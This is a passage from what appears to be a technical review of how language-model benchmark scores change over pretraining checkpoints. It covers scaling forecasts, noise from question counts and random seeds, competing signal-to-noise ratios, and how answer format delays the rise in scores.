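- **Small gains or erratic scores.** WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 81 to 82.5 percent, and the science test GPQA gained 2 points from 28. Minerva Math moved between 25 and 35 and ended at 27, slightly below where it started.

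The researchers described these groups without computing a trend statistic, and the groups overlap. IFEval gained more points than BBH, and a 2-point gain counts as moderate on ARC-Challenge but small on GPQA. The token counts also exclude the original model's earlier training, so most of the improvement on WinoGrande may have come before the first point on the curve.

The Minerva Math result is especially doubtful. A separate table in *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* gives 45.3 percent on Minerva Math and 78.5 percent on GSM8K for what appears to be the same model at the end of this stage, whereas the curves show 27 and 85. The test setup most likely differed. If so, a different prompt or scoring rule might also have produced a different trend.

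A much longer record comes from *ZGCM-1* (2026), in which a Chinese team trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model from scratch. The team tested 54 checkpoints, from 40 billion to 4.19 trillion tokens, with fixed settings and a constant learning rate. It took token counts from the training logs, so they are exact even where the amount of text per training step was changing. The table below shows seven of the eleven benchmarks. Each score averages five checkpoints, and the last two columns give the gain per doubling of tokens, measured between the midpoints of those groups.

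| Benchmark | About 0.05 trillion tokens | About 1.0 trillion | About 2.5 trillion | About 3.9 trillion | Points per doubling, 1.0 to 2.5 | Points per doubling, 2.5 to 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.4 | 48.3 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| HellaSwag | 24.6 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50.7 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
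| GSM8K | 11.5 | 38.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 14.3 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval | 13.7 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 1.2 | 25.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 18.2 | 23.6 |

All eleven benchmarks rose from the first group of checkpoints to the last. The team notes that most of the gain came early. By about 2.5 trillion tokens, MMLU had made 92 percent of its total improvement and ARC-Challenge 88 percent. Much of the apparent slowdown comes from counting tokens on a linear scale, because the last stretch covers only about 0.6 of a doubling. Per doubling, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag improved almost as fast as before, but MMLU slowed and GSM8K slowed sharply.

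WinoGrande has a perfect rank correlation but a trivial gain. Its average rises at every step across the four groups, so ρ and τ are both 1, but it rose only 0.16 points between about 1.0 and 2.5 trillion tokens. The team used between 50 and 200 WinoGrande questions, so this gain amounts to one more correct answer from five checkpoints together than from five earlier ones. GSM-Symbolic, a set of math problems, had only 50 questions, so each question is worth two points and its gains per doubling are rough.

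The *ZGCM-1* curves also mix the effects of token count and data composition. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team switched to training data with more code and mathematics and added text written to teach reasoning. The faster gains on HumanEval and GSM-Symbolic after that point may be due as much to the new data as to the number of tokens. The learning rate was constant, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the faster gains.

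*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides a comparison across a wide range of token counts at a fixed model size. Bordt and Pawelczyk took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it to a total of 210 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. The resulting model averaged 43.0 percent on 16 benchmarks, while the full version, trained on 4 trillion tokens, averaged 45.8 percent. Nineteen times as many tokens added less than 3 points, or about 0.7 per doubling.

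Individual benchmarks differed widely. TriviaQA gained 8.6 points and WinoGrande 6.4, while BoolQ stayed at 68.0 and MMLU fell from 27.8 to 26.9, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The shorter run benefited from a learning rate lowered to zero. If the longer run's rate stayed higher, the comparison understates the effect of the extra tokens. Two points are also too few to tell whether a score rose steadily or jumped, and the correlation between tokens and score is always 1 or −1 unless the two scores are equal.

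Comparing this result with *ZGCM-1* shows that a trend on one model is weak evidence about the benchmark itself. Over roughly similar numbers of tokens, MMLU scores rose 33 points in a model with 7.4 billion parameters but did not rise in one with 1.5 billion.

### Predicting a score from scale

A more demanding test is to predict a score before measuring it. Researchers fit a formula to scores from small or short training runs, use it to forecast the score of a larger run, and compare the forecast with the result. If the forecast is accurate, the score changes with training in a regular way, but the score may still improve with training even if the forecast is wrong.

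Gadre and colleagues used two formulas in sequence. The first predicts loss L from the amount of computation and the number of tokens per parameter. The second turns the loss into the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ determine how quickly the error rate drops as the loss falls. The forecast of average error over the 17 selected tasks was off by only 0.05 percent of the true value. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, off by 26 to 82 percent on HellaSwag, depending on the training data, and by 14 to 17 percent on LAMBADA. Forecasts that are too high and too low presumably cancel in the average. The accuracy of the average forecast also depended on including one model with 1.4 billion parameters, which took a fair amount of compute to train. Without that model in the fit, the forecast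 was off by 10.64 percent.

Bhagia and colleagues aimed at single tasks from the start. They trained 16 small models, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each, using about 1 percent of the computation that their two target models required. From these they predicted the loss on each benchmark's correct answers, measured in bits per byte of answer text, with the same kind of formula that describes ordinary loss. An S-shaped curve then converted this task loss into accuracy:

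$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

The constants a, b, k and L₀ are different for each benchmark. The shape makes sense because a weak model stays near chance whatever its exact loss, and a strong one cannot exceed 100 percent. The predictions were for two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, all in the cloze format, the predictions came within 2 points for both targets. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On ARC-Challenge, both models scored considerably higher than predicted.

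Noise explains part of the difference between tasks. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each task's loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of a small model. Tasks with more variation tended to have larger prediction errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks (confidence interval about 0.40 to 0.96, by the Fisher formula). They left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of the main eight tasks because of their noise, so the published average makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it would with all ten.

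When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy directly from model size and tokens, their average error exceeded 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula did far better on the benchmarks in their own study. Because the choice of formula matters so much, a failed forecast is weak evidence against a benchmark until someone has tried more than one formula. Krajewski and colleagues' basic formula assumes that unlimited training would lead to a perfect score, so they extend it for benchmarks where faulty questions make that impossible.

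Combined scores are easier to predict than single ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected results for 77 base models on eight benchmarks and computed the weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models. Within each family of related models, this sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, which explained over 90 percent of its variation. However, families often include only a few models, and a straight line fits a few points easily. GSM8K and MMLU had the largest weights in the sum, while TruthfulQA, which lacked a consistent trend in Tucano, had by far the smallest.

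The same is true of a more recent forecast. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts a model's score on CORE, a collection of 22 tasks, by fitting separate curves for 17 of them and scaling up the average. The predicted score was 0.384 and the measured score was 0.387. This accuracy helps with planning a training run, but a combined score can be this predictable even if scores on several of its tasks hardly change with training.

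Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks follow a simple law, which is the best available indication of how often single benchmarks pass. It doesn't directly count the benchmarks that rise with tokens, because they compared scores with loss, and loss depends on the text used to measure it. On the reading test CoQA, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code. Comparing scores with token counts within a single run avoids this ambiguity.

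A developer with only one training run can still apply the test by fitting a curve to the early checkpoints and forecasting the later ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) does this, using checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also uses a model's past scores, and predicts a range of likely values instead of a single one. The forecast should be compared with a baseline that assumes the score stays where it is. If the fitted curve predicts the later checkpoints no better than this baseline, the run offers no good evidence that the score was still changing with more tokens.

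## Telling a flat score from a noisy one

A benchmark curve can lack a visible trend because the score is flat, meaning it did not change, or because it is noisy, meaning it rose by less than the random variation in the measurement. Only a flat score is a finding about the model or the test, since a noisy one means the measurement was too coarse to detect the improvement. Telling them apart requires an estimate of the noise, which comes mainly from the limited number of questions, the random choices in each training run, and the small changes to the model between checkpoints.

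### The number of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its authors could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 50 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 95 percent interval extends about 3.1 points on either side. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

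The formula overstates the noise in a training curve, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. An unusually hard sample lowers all the scores by a similar amount and leaves the trend alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from chance in the model's answer to a given question. If p_i is the probability that the model gets question i right, the variance per question splits exactly into two parts:

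$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prediction noise}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{data noise}}$$

A model that always gets the same half of the questions right has only data noise. In the cloze and letter-choice formats, a checkpoint gives the same answers every time, so prediction noise arises only when a model writes free-form answers with some randomness.

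Comparing two checkpoints question by question removes much of the data noise. Suppose that on a 1,000-question test, a later checkpoint gets 60 questions right that an earlier one got wrong, and 40 wrong that the earlier one got right. The gain is 2 points. If both scores are near 50 percent and a developer treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the gain looks like chance. Using the 100 changed answers instead gives a standard error of only 1.0 point. This calculation requires each checkpoint's individual answers, so developers should keep them as well as the scores.

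### Random seed and data order

A paired comparison can show that two checkpoints differ, but not that the extra tokens caused the difference. Repeating the training run with a different seed might not produce the same difference. The seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator, and it determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of its training data.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this effect directly in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the initial parameters. Across 21 checkpoints of each model, they computed monotonicity, defined as the Kendall correlation between a benchmark's score and the order of the checkpoints. They did this for accuracy and for a continuous measure, such as the probability that the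 model gives to the correct option.

| Benchmark | Questions | Chance level (%) | Final score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from questions | Monotonicity of accuracy | Monotonicity of continuous measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 25 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
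| HumanEval | 164 | 0 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 0 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.77 | Not reported |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 33 | 46.7 | 0.55 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| COPA | 100 | 50 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| AGIEval | 2,546 | 20 | 23.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| MMLU, letter-choice | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

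COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, is the clearest case of noise hiding improvement. The models finished almost 29 points above chance, but the monotonicity of their accuracy was only 0.56. On the same 100 questions, the monotonicity of the probability measure was 0.90. On MMLU in the letter-choice format, changing the measure made hardly any difference because the models were still guessing. A developer can therefore use a continuous measure as a quick check. If it rises while accuracy fluctuates, the benchmark is noisy rather than flat.

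The check can fail. In Madaan and colleagues' table, the continuous measure is less monotonic on GSM8K and on AGIEval, a collection of human exams, although they state that it is more monotonic on every benchmark.

They also ran three of the benchmarks with only 100 questions each, which an earlier project had chosen to represent the full set. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points, and monotonicity fell from 0.99 to 0.84. On GSM8K, monotonicity fell from 0.74 to 0.32. The models and their training were the same, so the shorter tests alone made a fairly clear trend look weak.

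Madaan and colleagues describe the variation across seeds as generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the number of questions. But that interval extends almost two standard errors to each side, so it is fairer to compare the variation with one standard error, as in the table. The variation across seeds exceeded one standard error in five of their fourteen test setups, and by over 50 percent on BBH, letter-choice MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems. Independent changes on single questions could not produce this result, so many answers must have shifted together, for instance because some models favored one letter.

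Seeds can matter far more when developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they were studying. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized on a logic test from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model trained with the new seed answered "unknown" instead.

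They also give the usual formula for how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ between two training methods with 90 percent probability, at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each method, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per method and one of 3.2 points about 40. These numbers are rough, because three runs give a very poor estimate of σ. With the 0.80 points that Madaan and colleagues found for ARC-Challenge, two runs per method would be enough for a difference of 3 points, but a difference of 1 point would take 14.

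An average over many tests can look much steadier than the individual test scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of ordinarily trained models varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, while their score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, varied by 1.6 points. The estimated effect of training first on artificial data ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on BLiMP, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

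### Movement between neighboring checkpoints

Most developers cannot afford to repeat a pretraining run, so in *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate noise from a single run. They trained ten models of about a billion parameters with different initializations, and ten more with different data orders. They compared the variation among these models with that among the last checkpoints of a single run.

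Benchmarks that were noisy in one respect tended to be noisy in the others. The variation among the last checkpoints explained 82 percent of the differences between benchmarks in noise from initial parameters, and 86 percent of those in noise from data order. Heineman and colleagues therefore define noise as the standard deviation s of the last n checkpoint scores, m_1 to m_n, divided by their mean:

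$$\text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar{m}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(m_1-\bar{m})^2 + \dots + (m_n-\bar{m})^2}{n-1}$$

This is a good way to find out which benchmarks are noisier. It is less reliable for estimating the amount of seed noise, since two quantities can correlate closely and still differ in size.

Estimating the noise takes a fair number of checkpoints. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues took the standard deviation over 30 checkpoints as the true value and tested how often smaller samples came within 20 percent of it. On ARC-Challenge, samples of 5 checkpoints came that close 44 percent of the time, samples of 10 did 70 percent of the time, and samples of 20 did 98 percent of the time. The last figure is too high because each sample of 20 contained two thirds of the checkpoints used to calculate the true value.

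A real rise within the chosen stretch also inflates the standard deviation. One alternative in the same paper, total variation, avoids this by subtracting the net gain from the sum of all the movements. For scores U_0 to U_T, it is

$$\text{total variation} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}|U_t-U_{t-1}| - (U_T-U_0)\right)$$

which is zero for any curve that never falls.

Checkpoint noise can be large even on a test with many questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, dropped BoolQ from its test suite because models usually swung between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the less common one. The standard error formula does not account for these swings because it uses only the score and the number of questions.

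### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

How much noise a developer can accept depends on the size of the differences that the benchmark has to detect. Heineman and colleagues measure those differences as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models that used similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's mean score:

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar{m}}, \qquad \text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}$$

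If models score between 30 and 42 percent, and a single model's checkpoints vary around a similar mean with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the ratio of the gap between models to the standard deviation is 12/0.6, or 20. Only the highest and lowest scores determine the gap, so adding one very weak model would raise the ratio. The researchers also tried about 20 other measures of spread, and many gave similar results.

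They tested the ratio on a practical decision, the choice of training data. Developers often train a small model on each candidate dataset and use the winner for the large model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of datasets for which the small models and the large models agree on which is better:

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way at both sizes}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

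The 25 datasets in this experiment form 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 80 percent means agreement on 240 of them. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Without ties, decision accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation.

Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with about a billion. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.791, while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with it. HellaSwag scores, for example, vary little between checkpoints (low noise) but also differ little between models (low signal). Both signal and noise are higher on ARC-Challenge.

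Selected results from the study of 30 benchmarks show the pattern and its exceptions. The ratios are for models with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and the decision accuracies are for predictions from models with 150 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3 |
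| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3 |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 55.0 |
| Minerva Math | 1.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46.0 |

On GSM8K and Minerva Math, the small models' rankings predicted those of larger models about as well as chance. TriviaQA has the highest ratio in the table but a mediocre decision accuracy, so a high ratio does not guarantee that a ranking will carry over to larger models.

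Noisier tasks also tend to have larger prediction errors. The researchers used the method of Bhagia and colleagues to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from smaller models, and measured noise over the larger model's last 30 checkpoints. Across 30 tasks, noise and prediction error had a correlation of 0.653. The Fisher formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.82, which is probably too narrow because some of the tasks overlap. Noise also makes a single accurate forecast weaker evidence that the method works. If the larger model's score moves by 3 percent between checkpoints, a forecast within 2 percent may have been lucky.

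A low ratio is not good evidence that a benchmark's questions are faulty. An earlier audit found errors in at least 5 percent of the questions in 20 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Ten of those 20 were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios, compared with about 7 expected by chance.

### Three ratios with one name

Researchers use the term "signal-to-noise ratio" for at least three quantities. One is the ratio that Heineman and colleagues use. Two others divide a mean score by a standard deviation, taken either across seeds or across the checkpoints of a single run. Corrêa and colleagues used the checkpoint version to re-examine the Portuguese benchmarks. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the paper on the small Hindi model LilMoo, also uses it. Both credit earlier work on multilingual training data, but that work used the standard deviation across seeds.

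| Name used here | Numerator | Standard deviation in the denominator | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed ratio | Mean score of repeated runs | Across seeds | Madaan and colleagues |
| Checkpoint ratio | Mean score over one run | Across the checkpoints of that run | Corrêa and colleagues; *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* |
| Spread ratio | Gap between the best and worst of several models | Across the last checkpoints of one run | Heineman and colleagues; *Olmo 3* |

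The checkpoint ratio is unsuitable for finding trends because it counts a rise in the score as noise. Scores of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7.9, so the ratio is about 5. Scores of 39, 40, 41, 40 and 40 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.7, so the ratio is about 57. The ratio therefore ranks the flat curve above the steadily rising one. Total variation ranks them correctly, at 0 points for the rising curve and 0.5 for the flat one.

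The same thing happens with real benchmarks. These are some of the figures that Corrêa and colleagues report for SmolLM3-3B:

| Benchmark | Task | Average change between checkpoints (points) | Checkpoint ratio | Spearman correlation with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Reading comprehension | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 1.5 | 6.9 | 0.92 |
| FAQUAD NLI | Whether one text supports another | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
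| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation | 0.4 | 26.2 | 0.94 |
| ASSIN2 paraphrase | Whether two sentences mean the same | 2.5 | 29.0 | 0.27 |

Scores on Belebele, FAQUAD NLI and ASSIN2 paraphrase changed by the same average amount from one checkpoint to the next, yet their ratios range from 4.8 to 29.0. Belebele has the lowest ratio, 4.8, mainly because its score rose so much. Across all 18 test setups in the two suites that the researchers analyzed, the rank correlation between the checkpoint ratio and the strength of the trend is −0.19. A developer who kept only benchmarks with a ratio above 10 would drop Belebele and MMLU and keep FAQUAD NLI. Both research groups also looked at Spearman correlations, which reduces the harm from this flaw in the ratio.

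The seed ratio does not penalize a rise, but its numerator includes the points a model would earn by guessing. Madaan and colleagues report a ratio of 52 for letter-choice MMLU, where their models scored at chance, and 46 for ARC-Challenge, where they scored well above it. Subtracting the chance level from the mean before dividing gives about 2 for MMLU and 17 for ARC-Challenge, a much more sensible order.

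This correction also weakens one of their arguments for continuous measures. They report higher seed ratios for the continuous measure on every benchmark, but its average probability on MMLU is 0.2511, and guessing alone would give 0.25. With chance subtracted, switching to the continuous measure still raises the ratio on COPA, from 14 to 46, but lowers it on HellaSwag, from about 390 to 230. The improvement in monotonicity on small tests such as COPA is stronger evidence for continuous measures.

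The spread ratio avoids both faults, but it shows whether a benchmark can distinguish between models, not whether a score rises during one run. The closest equivalent for a trend is the gain over the run divided by the checkpoint noise.

### How noise limits a correlation

Noise also puts a ceiling on the correlation that a benchmark can have with anything, including the number of training tokens. Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus independent noise, and that the observed scores have k times the standard deviation of the noise alone. Noise then accounts for 1/k² of their variance. As Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, point out, the highest possible correlation is

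$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{k^2}}$$

If a benchmark's scores vary k times as much between models as between repeated runs, the highest correlation they can be expected to have with any other quantity is 0.42 for k = 1.1, 0.75 for k = 1.5 and 0.87 for k = 2. Schaeffer and Koyejo needed this ceiling for a set of models with different tokenizers. The developer had trained some of the models twice. Scores varied only 1.2 times as much between models as between repeated runs on MBPP, a programming test, and 2.4 times as much on BLiMP, a grammar test, so no quantity could be expected to correlate above 0.55 with the MBPP scores, however well it tracked programming ability.

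For a training curve, the ceiling depends on the gain. If a score rises in a straight line by G points over many evenly spaced checkpoints, the rise alone has a standard deviation of G/√12. With checkpoint noise of σ points, the expected Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{G/\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt{G^2/12+\sigma^2}}$$

A true rise of 3 points with noise of 1.5 points gives a correlation of only 0.5. The Tucano study counted a trend as clear when the correlation was above 0.6, and to reach 0.6 the rise has to be about 2.6 times the noise.

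On some of the Portuguese benchmarks, scores were so noisy that they would have had to rise a lot to reach a correlation of 0.6. SmolLM3-3B's scores on PT Hate Speech changed by an average of 11 points between checkpoints. If those changes were independent, normally distributed noise, the noise had a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the score would have had to rise by about 25 points to reach that correlation. On FAQUAD NLI, where the average change was 2.5 points, a rise of about 6 points would have been enough under the same assumption. The missing trend on FAQUAD NLI is therefore much better evidence of a flat score than the missing trend on PT Hate Speech.

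These calculations assume that the noise is additive and unrelated to the true score or the token count. They describe what to expect from many checkpoints, so a short series can exceed the ceiling by chance. A slow drift in the model's answers can also push the correlation, whether positive or negative, past the ceiling in size. The value of k is uncertain if it comes from a few repeated runs.

### When "no trend" means "cannot tell"

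A correlation near zero is compatible with a flat score and with a noisy one. An interval for the gain separates them better, and a developer can compute it from a single run:

1. Before looking at the curve, decide on the smallest gain that would matter, for example 3 points over the run.
2. Fit a straight line to the scores of n evenly spaced checkpoints and calculate the gain from the first to the last.
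3. Take the standard deviation of the scores around that line as the noise, σ.
4. Compute the standard error of the gain, and add and subtract 1.96 times that amount:

$$\text{SE(gain)} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12(n-1)}{n(n+1)}}$$

When a line is fitted to scores from evenly spaced checkpoints with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the total change is 0.81σ for 16 checkpoints and 0.48σ for 49. If the whole confidence interval for that change lies above zero, the score rose. If the interval includes zero but excludes the smallest gain that would matter, the score was flat for practical purposes. If it includes both, the data are too noisy to show whether the score was flat or rose by a meaningful amount.

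Suppose the fitted gain over 16 checkpoints is 0.5 points and a gain of 3 would matter. If the noise is 0.5 points, the interval for the gain runs from −0.3 to 1.3, so the score was flat. If the noise is 3 points, the interval runs from −4.3 to 5.3, so the score could have risen or fallen substantially.

The interval is too narrow if neighboring checkpoints have correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbors, it should be about 1.7 times as wide. If the curve clearly bends, a developer should fit the line against the logarithm of tokens and take the standard error from a regression program, because the simple formula assumes evenly spaced points. Even a narrow interval describes only one training run, so a developer should see the same result with at least a second seed before calling a benchmark flat for a whole class of models.

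## Benchmarks that are still too hard for the model

A score can be precise and still stay flat because the questions are too hard. The model then stays at chance level even if training is bringing it closer to the right answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question improves only when the model ranks the correct option first, so it does not reflect smaller gains.

### From the probability of the correct answer to accuracy

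Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the scoring of a multiple-choice question into four steps:

1. The program reads off the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option after the question.
2. It converts this into an ordinary probability, p(correct), which competes with everything else the model could have written.
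3. It divides by the total probability of the listed options:

$$p_{\text{relative}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

4. It gives one point if the correct option has the highest relative probability, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a question has four options. The table shows their relative probabilities at an early checkpoint and at two possible later ones, with natural logarithms:

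| Checkpoint | Correct option | Best wrong option | Other two options | Log-probability of correct option | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.15 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Later, case A | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.20 and 0.16 | −1.27 | 0 |
| Later, case B | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.24 | −1.27 | 1 |

In case A, the correct option has almost tripled its probability and the most likely wrong option has become less likely, but the model still scores zero on the question. In case B, the correct option has the same probability as in case A, but the model scores one because the wrong options share the rest evenly. With four options, the model always answers wrongly when the correct option's relative probability is below 0.25 and correctly when it is above 0.5. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

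A model at chance gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Its score does not change if training makes the correct answers to the other questions more probable, but each remains less probable than a wrong option. The score also does not change if the model learns answers only to questions it was already guessing correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link to scale by correlating its result with training computation for each question in twelve benchmarks, using five families of models. For a model of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of training tokens, so several of these comparisons are training curves. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Step 2 does not change the ranks, but after step 3 only about 40 percent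 of the questions were still above 0.75, and step 4 reduced the correlations further.

Some of the drop in correlation at step 4 comes simply from scoring answers as right or wrong. A question that switches only once, from wrong to right, has a rank correlation of at most about 0.87 with evenly spaced checkpoints, and the correlation exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of the run. The drop at step 3 is better evidence because the scores there are still continuous.

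The wrong options cause the drop at step 3. Their probabilities tend to rise with the correct option's, since a better model also gives more probability to other plausible answers. If all four probabilities double, the relative probabilities stay the same. But the increases are uneven. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability on wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude.

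Averaging over many questions does not cancel these differences. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them competes with the correct answer. An accurate forecast would therefore need a separate curve for every wrong option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit such curves reliably.

### How the format changes when a score starts to rise

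In the letter-choice format, a model must favor the right answer and also connect it with its label. Gu and colleagues ran MMLU in both the letter-choice and cloze formats during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The cloze score gave a useful signal early on, while the letter-choice score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens. After that, the letter-choice score overtook the cloze score, which leveled off. A developer who used only the letter-choice format and stopped at 300 billion tokens would have missed knowledge that the cloze format could already detect.

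The figure of 400 billion tokens applies to one model. The older OLMo-7B, even when fully trained, did better on MMLU in the cloze format (40.5 percent) than with letters, while the finished OLMo-7B-0424 reached 54.4 percent with letters. StableLM2-1.6B, a much smaller model, also did better with letters, so size alone does not determine when a model acquires the skill. The advantage of letters also depends on the test. On HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ, strong models' letter-choice scores only matched their cloze scores. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two formats in 22 models, also treats the difference as dependent on the task.

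Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how much of a jump in score can come from learning the answer format. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained 80 such copies further on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. With 5 percent practice questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not give valid answers. With 10 percent, one group of copies stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every copy scored around chance or better.

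All copies had the same knowledge in their remaining layers, so the jump from zero to 25 percent mostly reflects learning to answer with a letter. A scoring program that compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D would not show this jump, because even a model that never writes a letter would score about 25 percent.

Scores on free-answer questions can start to improve even later, because the model must get every part of the answer right. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gives each the same probability. At 0.5 per token, it produces the whole answer 0.1 percent of the time, at 0.8 about 11 percent, and at 0.9 about 35 percent. Steady progress on each token therefore produces a score that stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Gu and colleagues cite the weak early signal from free-answer, mathematics and programming tests as one reason for using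 multiple-choice questions with base models.

This order applies to different formats of the same question, not to different benchmarks. For example, TriviaQA requires free-form answers, but most of them are short facts, and Du and colleagues saw scores on it rise from the start of training.

### Loss thresholds

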